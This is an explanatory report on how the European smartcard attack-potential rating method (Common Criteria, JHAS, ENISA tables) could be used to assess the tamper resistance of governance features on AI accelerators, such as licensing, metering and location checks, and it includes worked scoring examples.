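# Smartcard attack evaluation applied to the tamper resistance of AI accelerators

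## What does an attacker want from an AI accelerator, and what protects it?

Smartcard attack evaluation is a European method for measuring how well a chip resists an attacker who has it on a laboratory bench. Before a chip goes into bank cards or passports, an independent laboratory attacks it and scores the effort each successful attack took. The laboratories work under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Each Common Criteria certificate applies only to a precisely defined target of evaluation (TOE) and is no evidence about anything outside it. For example, a TOE may include a chip and its cryptographic software but not the payment application that a bank loads later.

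An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic behind neural networks. Developers of the largest AI models run hundreds of thousands of these chips, and only a few companies design or make them, which is why some researchers and legislators want to govern AI through its hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main proposals, following a workshop in August 2024. Most of them rely on governance features, which are functions in the chip that report or limit its use, such as licensing, metering or location checks. The value of such a feature depends largely on how hard it is to defeat. Smartcard laboratories have a scale for rating that difficulty, but they developed it on much smaller chips.

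### Inside the package

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which the company described in 2025, is an example of the current chips an attacker might target. According to Nvidia, it contains two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A link carrying 10 terabytes a second joins the dies, so programmers can treat them as a single processor with 208 billion transistors. Lynskey's lecture slides, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, put the dies of the preceding Blackwell chip at roughly 800 square millimetres each.

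Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor dies and together hold 288 gigabytes. Each stack is twelve memory dies high, which Lockwood also lists in his notes on the part. The HBM stores an AI model's weights while the chip works on them. An interposer, a layer of dense wiring inside the package, connects the processor to its HBM over a path 8,192 bits wide. None of that wiring leaves the package, so an attacker has to get inside the package to tap it.

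Below the interposer, a substrate spreads the microscopic contacts out to a circuit board, which carries the voltage regulators and the connections to other accelerators and the host computer. A metal lid or frame protects the silicon from above. A cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, sits on top.

The cold plate has to remove a lot of heat, because Blackwell Ultra can draw 1,400 watts, compared with 1,200 for Blackwell and 700 for the earlier Hopper generation. These processors run on roughly one volt, so the board has to supply on the order of a thousand amperes. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, has the same general layout. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists two dies with 336 billion transistors and 288 gigabytes of a newer HBM, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* describes a server tray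 cooled entirely by water at 45 °C.

A smartcard chip is typically a single die of a few square millimetres. It draws well under a watt through a handful of contacts and needs no cooling. Blackwell Ultra has hundreds of times as much processor silicon and can use more than a thousand times the power. Even simple laboratory work is therefore harder, because an attacker who removes the cold plate to reach the package must find another way to cool the chip before running it under load. Much of the published research on hardware security concerns smartcards and other low-power chips, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, and engineers have not extensively tested the established protections on the kind of chip that trains AI models.

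### What a governance feature depends on

Licensing involves most of the relevant parts. Under the offline licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator or another issuer gives the chip's owner a digitally signed message that permits a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation. When the allowance runs out, a throttle slows the chip or shuts it down until the owner gets a new licence. Intel already runs a commercial scheme of this type, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions on a chip they have.

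An owner who wants to compute without permission could try to forge a licence, reuse an old one, or copy one from another chip. A different value stored on the chip protects against each attack. The issuer's public key lets the chip check a licence's signature, a counter holding the latest licence's number lets it reject earlier ones, and a permanent device identity ties each licence to one chip. Designers often keep such values in fuses, tiny links on the die that can be burned out once to store a bit permanently.

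None of these values has to be secret. An attacker gains nothing by reading the issuer's public key, but an attacker who could replace it with their own could sign licences indefinitely.

The counter is hard to build because it has to keep its value when the power goes off, and the owner decides when that happens. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it cannot keep up with a running count of arithmetic operations. One compromise would be to copy the count to flash at intervals, perhaps hourly, and to add a capacitor with enough energy for a final copy when the supply fails. For a number that changes rarely, such as the number of licences used, burning one fuse per step might be enough. Accelerators already have performance counters, which help programmers find out why their code is slow, but the user can reset them, so they cannot serve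 as evidence against the user.

Reports about a chip's work or location depend on a secret private key. Each chip would sign its reports with its own key, and a verifier would check the signature against a registered public key. To check location, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs and returns it, and the delay gives an estimate of the distance. Using several servers narrows down the region. An owner who extracted the private key could load it into another device, leave that device at the approved address and ship the accelerator somewhere else.

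Nvidia's own version of location tracking, Fleet Intelligence, is software. In late 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use this anti-smuggling technology, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported.

Keys and counters are of little use if the owner can load firmware that ignores them. The root of trust, the block on a chip that holds its keys, is meant to prevent this. At start-up, it verifies the maker's signature on the firmware before letting it run, a check called secure boot. If firmware enforces the licence, an attacker who got altered firmware past this check could skip the metering without touching the keys or the counter.

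The root of trust must also be able to stop the compute engines. Secure boot does this by preventing a chip with bad firmware from starting at all. To stop a job when a licence expires partway through, the root of trust needs a path to the clocks, the arithmetic units or the memory interface. An attacker who cuts or overrides that path can run the chip without extracting any of its secrets. Signals sent to the root of trust need protection too. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a security module can work perfectly and still produce a worthless result if someone has corrupted its inputs. For example, it could correctly sign a report of a false meter reading.

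How many chips an attacker has to break depends on the feature. To run a thousand unlicensed accelerators, an owner would have to get around the licence on each one. Limits on how many accelerators may be linked together look weaker, because separate groups of chips can each train a copy of the same model and exchange only averaged gradients, the numerical updates from which the model learns. A few compromised devices might be enough to connect the groups.

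### When the owner is the attacker

Accelerators already have security functions, but makers designed them for a different threat. A cloud customer rents machines from a provider and wants to keep data and models from the provider's administrators and from other customers. Confidential computing does this by running the customer's work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the machine that the provider's software cannot look into. The customer partly distrusts the provider, which owns the hardware, but a provider that took chip packages apart to steal from its clients would risk its business.

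A governance feature restricts the chip's owner. An owner who attacks the chip can keep it for years, buy spares to practise on, choose the laboratory and vary the power supply at will, with no guard to get past. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users' privacy and secrets, whereas monitoring makes the users themselves possible attackers. Some of those users may be governments, with large budgets and perhaps no concern about being found out.

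NVIDIA's account of Blackwell Ultra contains no claim of resistance to an attacker who opens the package or tampers with its power supply. This omission proves little, because the account is a product description and not a formal threat model. The company does advertise a TEE that extends to the GPU and its input and output, as well as protection for NVLink, the connection between accelerators. These help against hostile software and against someone who listens in on the links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues state that the present physical security of TEEs does not cover untrusted operators or machines that nobody inspects. The same goes for meters, counters and non-volatile memory, which were designed with other threats in mind. All of them would need fresh testing, since their use in governance would make them much more attractive to attack.

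Smartcard makers have long had to assume that a cardholder may be an attacker. Banks issue cards to millions of strangers, and pay-television companies send them to viewers who may try to watch without paying. The chip in such a card is the best-known example of a secure element, a small chip built to protect keys from an attacker who holds it. The root of trust in an accelerator has a similar job, but it may share a very large die with the compute engines it is supposed to control. An evaluator could define the target of evaluation (TOE) as the root of trust alone, the whole package, or a sealed enclosure containing the accelerator, and each choice would lead to a different certificate.

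### Three families of attack

A side-channel attack recovers secrets from power use, electromagnetic emission or timing. The current a chip draws while encrypting depends very slightly on the data and the key, so an attacker who records enough operations may be able to work out the key statistically. On an accelerator, the main target would be the private key the chip uses to sign its reports. The techniques keep improving, and attackers now use machine learning to defeat defences that used to work.

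Fault injection means disturbing a chip with voltage, light or electromagnetic pulses so that it makes an error that helps the attacker. A disturbance during a signature check may make the chip accept firmware or a licence that it should have rejected, without the attacker having to learn any key. Start-up checks, licence checks and counter updates are therefore the natural targets.

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and reads or changes the circuit. The instruments come from the semiconductor industry, which uses them to find out why chips fail. Scanning electron microscopes image the circuit, and focused ion beams remove or deposit material at a chosen point. Both instruments are getting cheaper, but smaller features, additional metal layers and advanced packaging make it harder to find the right spot on a modern chip. In an AI accelerator, the parts of concern are the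 fuses and the wiring between the root of trust and the compute engines.

Some attacker with enough money will probably succeed by one of these routes, but a measure that can be defeated may still count as tamper-resistant. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if defeating it costs more than some relevant attackers can pay, and tamper-proof only if none of them has the means to defeat it. Many different chips would count as tamper-resistant under this definition.

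### What the law requires

No US law yet requires security functions of this kind on AI chips, though by early December 2026 Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The final text had not yet been published, and both chambers still had to vote. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed for the House bill in June, *Amendment to Rules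 Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), specifies no level of tamper resistance. It would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism on exported data-centre AI chips that "enables reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them, and it accepts on-site audits and software-based location pings among such mechanisms. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Within two years of enactment, the department would have to report how susceptible various anti-tampering methods are to manipulation and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale, but the text prescribes no method for making that estimate.

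## Who writes the rules for attacking smartcards, and how does a laboratory apply them?

Laboratories attack smartcards under rules that the smartcard industry helped to write. Common Criteria supplies only a general structure, because its requirements have to suit any IT product. Tony Boswell, a British evaluator who had worked on smartcard requirements since 1995, wrote in his abstract for CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* that generic requirements do little to make results consistent between laboratories. He added that they leave open whether the attacks a laboratory tries are anywhere near the state of the art.

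### From ISCI to JHAS

The industry responded with the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), whose members wanted laboratories to interpret the standard in the same way so that customers could compare certificates. Merle, who was technical manager of the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI and spoke for ISCI, describes it in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* as an informal group of chip makers, card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers.

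The group later came under the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), the documents in which European certification bodies agree how to apply Common Criteria, and became the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). Its main product is a document for rating attack potential, a score for the total effort an attack takes. The version history in Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) goes back to 2002, and the document became mandatory for smartcard evaluations in 2006. Government agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom contributed to the 2013 edition and acknowledged the work of vendors and laboratories in ISCI and JHAS.

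Industry still runs the group through Eurosmart, the trade association for makers of smartcards and secure chips. The director, Laurent di Russo, comes from the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* lists the members as certification bodies, other certification schemes, laboratories, developers and end users. The end users are presumably organisations that issue or rely on cards, such as payment schemes, rather than individual cardholders.

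Merle gave several reasons why smartcards needed their own rating table. Researchers attack smartcards intensively, so the state of the art moves quickly, and a powerful attack may be cheap. Card issuers also wanted to rate the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, because the general Common Criteria method combines the two. Once someone publishes a working script online, only the effort of repeating the attack protects the issuer.

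*Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012) reported that smartcards had over 500 Common Criteria certificates, more than any other kind of product. By then, certifiers had realised that the same assurance level might mean different things for a smartcard and for a larger product. They were moving to a lower assurance level for most product types, except smartcards and payment terminals, and planned to set up expert communities for other technologies, modelled on ISCI and JHAS.

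### From JIL documents to EU law

The rating document is now part of European Union law. In January 2024, the European Commission adopted Regulation 2024/482, which set up the EUCC, the Union's Common Criteria certification scheme. An annex to the regulation lists the "state-of-the-art documents" that evaluations under the scheme must follow, including a lightly adapted version of the JIL rating document. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), which represents the member states, must endorse a new version before the Commission can add it to the annex.

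On 11 March 2025, the ECCG endorsed a draft of version 2 of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The draft carried a notice that it was not yet binding and might still change. Version 2 became law through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) of 8 December, and ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), dates the final text 16 December 2025. Version 2 applies to certifications begun from 29 December 2025, while those already under way may keep the earlier version. Eurosmart (2025) had asked for this in August so that laboratories would not have to redo work in the middle of an evaluation.

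The February draft follows the document it is based on, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), almost word for word. A few edits shift authority from the expert group, JHAS, to the EU scheme. When a laboratory uses a new kind of attack, the effort of developing it counts towards the score until a certification body decides that the attack has matured. Under the JIL text, JHAS then harmonises that decision between countries, but in the draft this happens "under the EUCC scheme". The draft also keeps the JIL text's time budget but calls the figures requirements instead of guidance, although a laboratory may still depart from them if it gives the certification body its reasons.

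### One evaluation

Suppose a chip maker wants a certificate at AVA_VAN.5, the highest Common Criteria level of vulnerability analysis, which requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The maker first writes a security target, which defines the target of evaluation (TOE), its configuration and the protections it claims. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2024), real attackers can step outside these boundaries by tricking a user, running the device in an uncertified configuration or attacking the factory. An evaluation covers the factory separately, through inspections of the sites where the maker develops and produces the chip.

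An accredited evaluation laboratory, which official texts call an ITSEF, then studies the design, using confidential documents that an outside attacker would have to steal or do without. The evaluators look for weaknesses and work out attack paths of one or more steps. A laboratory may skip penetration testing for a path if it can show by argument that the path contains no weakness, so Eurosmart (2019) called it a misconception that a full vulnerability assessment always includes such testing. The reliability of that argument depends on how well the evaluators understand the design.

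Evaluators use a shared catalogue to choose which attacks to test. Its main families are physical attacks, fault injection, side-channel attacks, attacks on the random number generator, misuse of the maker's test functions, and software attacks. Boswell outlined how a new attack enters the catalogue. Researchers first demonstrate it under ideal conditions, then make it practical and study countermeasures, while the certification community can do little but watch. Later, laboratories build test benches for it and developers start to defend against it. When the community understands the attack well enough to publish an example rating, resistance to it becomes a clear requirement for certification. Power analysis went through this process, as did fault injection with light and lasers aimed at the back of the chip.

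Boswell also said that the number of attacks keeps growing but evaluators get no more time to try them, and that an attack that worked in one laboratory may be hard to reproduce in another.

ENISA's draft allows about three person-months for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, on top of the vulnerability analysis, the same figure as in the 2013 edition. The budget depends on how many cryptographic services and interfaces the chip has, so an accelerator would presumably need much more if its TOE were the whole package. For a smartcard chip, evaluators have to cover every attack family on the list in three person-months, and they will seldom have time to complete every attack.

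Evaluators can extrapolate from a partial attack instead of completing it. If measurements reveal 96 bits of a 128-bit key, about four billion possibilities remain for the other 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try them all quickly, so the evaluators can count the key as lost without running the search. If the measurements revealed only 28 bits, the search would be hopeless, and the evaluators would need another way to get the rest before they could claim a successful attack.

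Evaluators also extrapolate time, because the score should reflect how long the attack would take an attacker, which may be longer than they spent on it. Under the draft rules, a laboratory may credit an attack with more than four months of work if its measurements show how the effort scales. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another sample by following a script, and the laboratory often estimates the effort this would take without doing it.

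If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to run extra tests and tell the certification body. It may not take the time for these tests from other attacks, so a developer can't use objections to displace tests the chip might fail.

When the testing time runs out, the laboratory scores the attacks that worked and explains its reasoning in an evaluation technical report. A single judgement, such as whether an attack needed an expert or only a trained operator, can greatly affect the outcome. The developer may challenge the calculation before certification, and the laboratory, the developer and the certification body then discuss it. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

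### Software on a certified chip

Card makers often buy a certified chip and add their own operating system or application. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory assesses this software running on the chip without repeating the whole chip evaluation. The laboratory that evaluated the chip provides the information needed for this assessment in a special report, which the certification scheme controls. Testing then takes roughly one to three person-months, depending on how complex the software is.

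The second laboratory still has to attack the finished product, because software can undermine a chip's protections or fail to make up for its weaknesses. Christophe Giraud, who led the security group at the card maker Oberthur Technologies, wrote in his abstract for the CARDIS workshop that some chips leaked information in such complex ways that programmers had to rewrite their countermeasures completely. He also wrote that an attack combining side-channel analysis with fault injection could still extract the key from software that had defences against each.

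Merle described how laboratories use special test chips called open samples. Some run test software with no security features, so that evaluators can tune their equipment before attacking the real software, which has countermeasures. Others hold known keys, so that evaluators can quickly check whether an attack has recovered the right value.

Composite evaluation makes it cheap to certify many products on one chip, but those products may all inherit any flaw the chip's evaluators missed. An accelerator maker could in principle use composite evaluation too, by running licensing firmware on a certified root of trust.

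### What outsiders can read

The rating document is free to download. It gives the scoring rules in full, but for each family of attacks it gives only a general description and the effect on the TOE. The detailed catalogue is restricted, and laboratories get it through the certification bodies. The 2025 regulation requires ENISA to publish the security target for each EUCC certificate in English, so readers can check what a certificate covers. Eurosmart wanted makers to release only versions with the sensitive details removed. The laboratory justifies its scores in the evaluation technical report, which is not public.

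Eurosmart (2026) welcomed a provision in the planned revision of EU certification law that would let ENISA restrict access to technical specifications for security reasons, and gave the EUCC attack catalogues as an example. The case for secrecy is strong, since publishing a complete catalogue would save attackers much of the work that the score is supposed to measure. But outside researchers then cannot tell whether a certified chip was tested against a particular new attack, or whether the catalogue has fallen behind the published literature.

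### Vendors as rule-makers

Vendors know how their chips work and which attacks have worked against them, and they follow the market for laboratory instruments. Officials would struggle to get this knowledge elsewhere. Boswell argued that an effective community must include everyone with a stake, including competitors, and have enough authority to get its solutions adopted. He said that technical detail and discussion within the community had made ratings more consistent. The number of certificates suggests that customers found them useful. However, much of the praise comes from participants. Merle spoke for ISCI, Boswell helped to develop the rules, and Eurosmart runs JHAS.

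At AVA_VAN.5, a chip fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores too low, so its vendor benefits when the rules assign an attack more points. Instruments that are expensive or hard to obtain raise the score. According to ENISA's draft, manufacturers usually know where to procure sophisticated tools and control most of the second-hand market. The companies best able to judge how easily an attacker could get a focused ion beam would therefore benefit from overstating the difficulty. They would also benefit if the community took longer to declare a new attack mature, because developing the attack would continue to add points to its score.

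Other members of JHAS have reasons to resist a company that tries to bend a rule in its favour. An issuer that has to replace broken cards wants strict tests, and a vendor whose chip withstands an attack may be glad to see a rival's chip fail. The certification body makes the final decision on each rating, and the member states must endorse each new edition of the document. These checks probably make it difficult for one company to bend a rule. They protect less against an assumption that suits every vendor, and outsiders who cannot read the detailed catalogue would have difficulty noticing one.

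The group's membership also affects which problems its rules address. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, complained that evaluators apply the JHAS method beyond its intended use because few accepted alternatives exist. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that sets standards for secure elements and trusted execution environments, and O'Donoghue chairs its group of attack experts. He found the method too focused on physical attacks, particularly fault injection, and poorly suited to connected devices with complex software and frequent updates, where attackers often chain several flaws together. His group is preparing its own catalogue and ratings, but it too works in private, and members must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

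O'Donoghue's complaint about physical attacks applies less to governance features on AI accelerators, since an owner who wants to defeat such a feature has physical access to the chip. His point about software matters more, because an accelerator runs far more code than a smartcard. A group rating attacks on accelerators would therefore need software specialists as well as people from JHAS.

It would also have a different balance of interests. Card issuers suffer when a card fails, so they can counterbalance the vendors in JHAS. The buyers of accelerators are the potential attackers, and some of them would gain from weak tests or from seeing the catalogue. Only a few companies make the chips, so rivals would also check each other less than they do in the smartcard industry. Governments would probably have to take the issuers' place, and they would need engineers who could argue with a chip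 maker about a score.

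## How is an attack on a chip turned into a score?

When an attack succeeds, the laboratory rates what the attack required in six categories: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of chips, equipment, and access to special test samples. Each rating is worth a fixed number of points. The laboratory does this once for identification (devising the attack and proving that it works) and again for exploitation (repeating it on another chip). The score, called the attack potential, is the sum of all the points.

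The table shows the points in ENISA's February 2025 draft of version 2, the edition that now applies in the European Union.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by justified extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
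| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to the TOE | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
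| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

Evaluators can also rate time, knowledge, access or samples with known secrets as "not practical". One such rating normally puts the attack in the highest band, whatever the other points add up to.

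### Why there are two phases

Identification ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. For exploitation, evaluators assume a different attacker who has the script and all the background information that goes with it. In a laser attack, for example, the first attacker may spend weeks finding where on the chip and when a pulse has a useful effect. The second attacker gets both from the script, so they need less time and often less skill. ENISA describes this full sharing as the worst case, because criminals who profit from an attack may not want to share it with rivals.

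Card issuers wanted identification and exploitation rated separately, but ENISA still adds the two scores together because a complete attack needs both. The two are weighted differently, so a few hours' work scores one point in identification and three in exploitation, presumably because the attacker has to repeat the exploitation on every chip.

An attack may consist of several steps, but the laboratory rates them together as one attack. For expertise, knowledge and equipment, it normally counts only the highest level that any step requires.

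### What the factors measure

Elapsed time is an estimate of how long an attacker would need. Whether that time is rated "not practical" depends on how the chip is used. If a bank blocks a lost card within days, an attacker gains nothing by extracting that card's key in a week. If the card holds a key for the whole payment system, an attack could be worthwhile even after a year. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, about how long issuers keep a generation of cards in use. An accelerator that its owner can keep and study for years is closer to the card with the system-wide key.

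Expertise has three basic levels. A layman has no particular skill, while a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings described in a tool's manual. An expert can also innovate, for example by implementing an attack from a new paper or adapting a known one to unfamiliar defences. Some instruments are so hard to operate that using them is enough for the expert rating, even if every step of the attack is well known. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. The laboratory must set aside its own experience, including any unpublished procedure from an earlier evaluation, and rate the attack as an outsider would find it.

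The score for knowledge of the TOE depends on how well the developer protects the information an attacker needs. Public information is on the internet or goes to any customer, and restricted information goes to other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Only particular teams, and outsiders with a specific contract and a need to know, can see sensitive information. Critical information has stronger physical and computer security. Only a few individuals know critical+ information, and it may be understandable only with the developer's own design tools. Auditors have to check that sensitive and critical information is protected as well as the developer claims, including at subcontractors such as lithography mask makers. The laboratory doesn't score the same information again in exploitation, because the script already contains what the second attacker needs.

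The score for access to the TOE depends mainly on how many chips the attacker needs. An attacker may need several because the attack works only on some chips, destroys some, or combines information from different ones. ENISA also gives extra points if the package is part of the TOE and is hard to remove, and it treats very large numbers of chips as not practical.

### What counts as expensive equipment

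Laboratories classify equipment mainly by its purchase price, new or refurbished. Equipment costing up to 10,000 euros is standard. ENISA's examples include power supplies, low-end oscilloscopes, workstations for disturbing a chip's supply voltage, and a high-end GPU card. Equipment costing between 10,000 and 200,000 euros is specialised, including high-end laser workstations, high-end oscilloscopes, stations for placing tiny probes on a chip, and 3D X-ray machines. Anything more expensive is bespoke, such as an atomic force microscope or a workstation for reverse-engineering chips. Low-end focused ion beams and scanning electron microscopes are rated as specialised, and high-end models as bespoke.

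An attacker may not have to pay these prices. Renting a focused ion beam for a few days costs far less than buying one, and ENISA allows a laboratory to reconsider the bespoke rating if attackers can rent the instrument. A university may also own one that an attacker could use. Finding someone who can operate it may be harder, so ENISA expects the ratings for equipment and expertise to be consistent with each other.

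An attack that needs two clearly different specialised test benches counts as bespoke. Benches for side-channel attacks and fault injection are usually too similar for this, and the second one adds only one point. ENISA also says that an attack using bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate, the band that starts at 25 points. The table usually gives this result anyway. Bespoke equipment in both phases is worth 11 points and an expert in both is worth 9, so the attack needs only five more to reach 25. An attack that takes a few days to identify and a few hours to repeat scores those five points for time.

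### From the total to a certificate

ENISA divides the totals into five bands. The names describe the attackers that the chip can withstand.

| Total points | Chip resists attackers with | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

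FMV, the agency responsible for Sweden's Common Criteria scheme, matches AVA_VAN.2 with Basic attackers. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for secure elements, matches AVA_VAN.4 with Moderate attackers and AVA_VAN.5 with High.

The lowest-scoring successful attack decides the result. If a laboratory finds four attacks that score 35 and one that scores 26, the chip withstands attackers only up to the Moderate level and fails AVA_VAN.5. The developer can't offset the low score with the higher ones.

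### Two attacks, line by line

ENISA's simplest worked example is a laser attack on an invented product, a vulnerable chip with a bare die, so the attacker has no package to remove. The attacker uses light pulses to get past an authentication check. The attack takes more than a week but less than a month to set up and carry out, and another attacker can repeat it within a week. Both the original attack and the repeat require only proficient skills, public information, fewer than ten chips and an ordinary laser bench, which counts as specialised equipment.

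The second example comes from *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?* (Thiebeauld, 2015), a talk he gave as chief executive of the security company eShard. The attack extracts a complete key for AES, a standard encryption algorithm, by measuring a secure element's power use and analysing the measurements statistically. The first attacker is an expert with critical design information who takes up to a month. The second is proficient, has no confidential information, and follows the first attacker's script in less than a day.

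| Factor | Laser, identification | Laser, exploitation | Power analysis, identification | Power analysis, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month: 3 | Under one week: 4 | Under one month: 3 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
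| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | Not allowed | None listed: 0 | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | 8 | 10 | 17 | 9 |

The laser attack scores 8 + 10 = 18, which is rated Basic. A chip vulnerable to it could not get a certificate above AVA_VAN.2. The power analysis scores 17 + 9 = 26, which is rated Moderate and is five points below the 31 that Thiebeauld gave as the requirement. All his ratings have the same values in the current table, so the total is still 26.

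Six of those 26 points are for the confidentiality of the design documents, twice as many as for the measuring equipment in the same phase. If the developer had published the same information, the attack would score 20 and the chip would drop two bands to Basic, even though the circuit and the measurements would be the same. A company that published the design of a governance feature so that outsiders could check it would lose these points too.

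### Open samples and sibling products

An evaluator attacking a finished chip with a laser may have to try a huge number of combinations of beam size, energy, position and timing. If the chip disables itself when it detects an attack, the evaluator may also use up many samples. On an open sample, the evaluator can run a custom test program and scan for weak spots without setting off those defences. The evaluator then attacks the promising spots on the real product.

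In a sample with known secrets, the chip's defences remain in place, but the evaluator knows or chooses the key. Some side-channel attacks need such a sample, because the attacker must first learn, often with machine learning, how the chip's power use varies with the key.

Since outside attackers would have to steal these samples or get them from an insider, ENISA gives points for how closely the developer guards them. The points range from zero for a sample that anyone can get to nine for one that never leaves the developer's organisation. ENISA also gives nine points for critical secrets, and its examples include keys for signing firmware updates. The points count only in identification, because the second attacker has to break the real product.

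A laboratory that uses special samples calculates the score twice. It first estimates what the attack would take without them, then rates the work as carried out and adds the points for the samples. The lower total normally counts. Suppose the evaluators in Thiebeauld's example had needed samples with known keys, which the developer guards at the sensitive level. The attack as carried out would score 26 + 5 = 31, just enough to pass. But if an attacker could do the same work without the samples in a little over a month, the estimate without them would be 28, and the chip would fail. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not.

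As an exception, an attack that would be impractical without open samples is rated "not practical" if the samples are not publicly available and the developer formally declares that users in the field cannot access the function the evaluator relied on. This exception can turn a failure into a pass, so the developer must also consider sibling products, which are already on the market and share important features with the TOE but have fewer active defences or more functions. An attacker could buy one and practise on it instead of stealing an open sample.

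The developer has to analyse this threat, and the laboratory lowers the points for the sample if a sibling offers the same opportunity. If anyone can buy the sibling but its usefulness is not publicly known, the sample counts as restricted and scores two points for the effort of discovering the connection. A sample that would otherwise have scored nine points therefore drops to two.

The problem could be serious for accelerators. If a company used the same root of trust in a development board or a cheaper graphics card that let users load their own keys, an attacker could study the root of trust's side-channel behaviour on that device. The accelerator's certificate would then depend partly on the company's decisions about its other products.

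### Secrets that every device shares

Exploitation usually earns no points if the first attacker has extracted a master key that all the devices share. The script can include the key, so the second attacker doesn't need to attack a chip.

Whether chips share a key can change the score a lot. Suppose extracting a key takes an expert (5 points) more than a month (5), with critical design information (6), specialised equipment (3) and fewer than ten samples (0). Identification then scores 19. If every chip has its own key, and extracting another takes an expert (4) up to a week (4) with similar equipment (4), exploitation adds 12. The total is 31, and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5. If all chips share the key, exploitation adds nothing and the total stays at 19, which is only Basic.

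O'Donoghue contrasts smartcards, which often protect shared keys, with trusted execution environments, which usually give each device its own identity and use public-key cryptography. Extracting one of those keys breaks only one device, unless someone finds an easy way to recover the others. Governance features could use either shared or separate keys. After the first extraction, an attack would still receive exploitation points if each accelerator signed its location checks with a separate key, but not if every accelerator held the same secret key for a licensing scheme.

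### Can the points be added?

The points in ENISA's table are not based on costs or records of real attacks. An attack can score two more points in identification by using a 150,000-euro laser bench instead of 5,000-euro equipment, 90 chips instead of nine, or five weeks instead of three. Few attackers would find these three increases equally burdensome.

The total does not measure the attacker's spending either, because several of the scales rise by multiples. In the time column, for example, the steps go from an hour to a day, a week and a month. Points on such a scale work roughly like logarithms, so adding them is like multiplying the quantities they represent. Expenses, however, simply add up. An attacker who spends 100,000 euros on a laser and 50,000 on wages has spent 150,000 euros.

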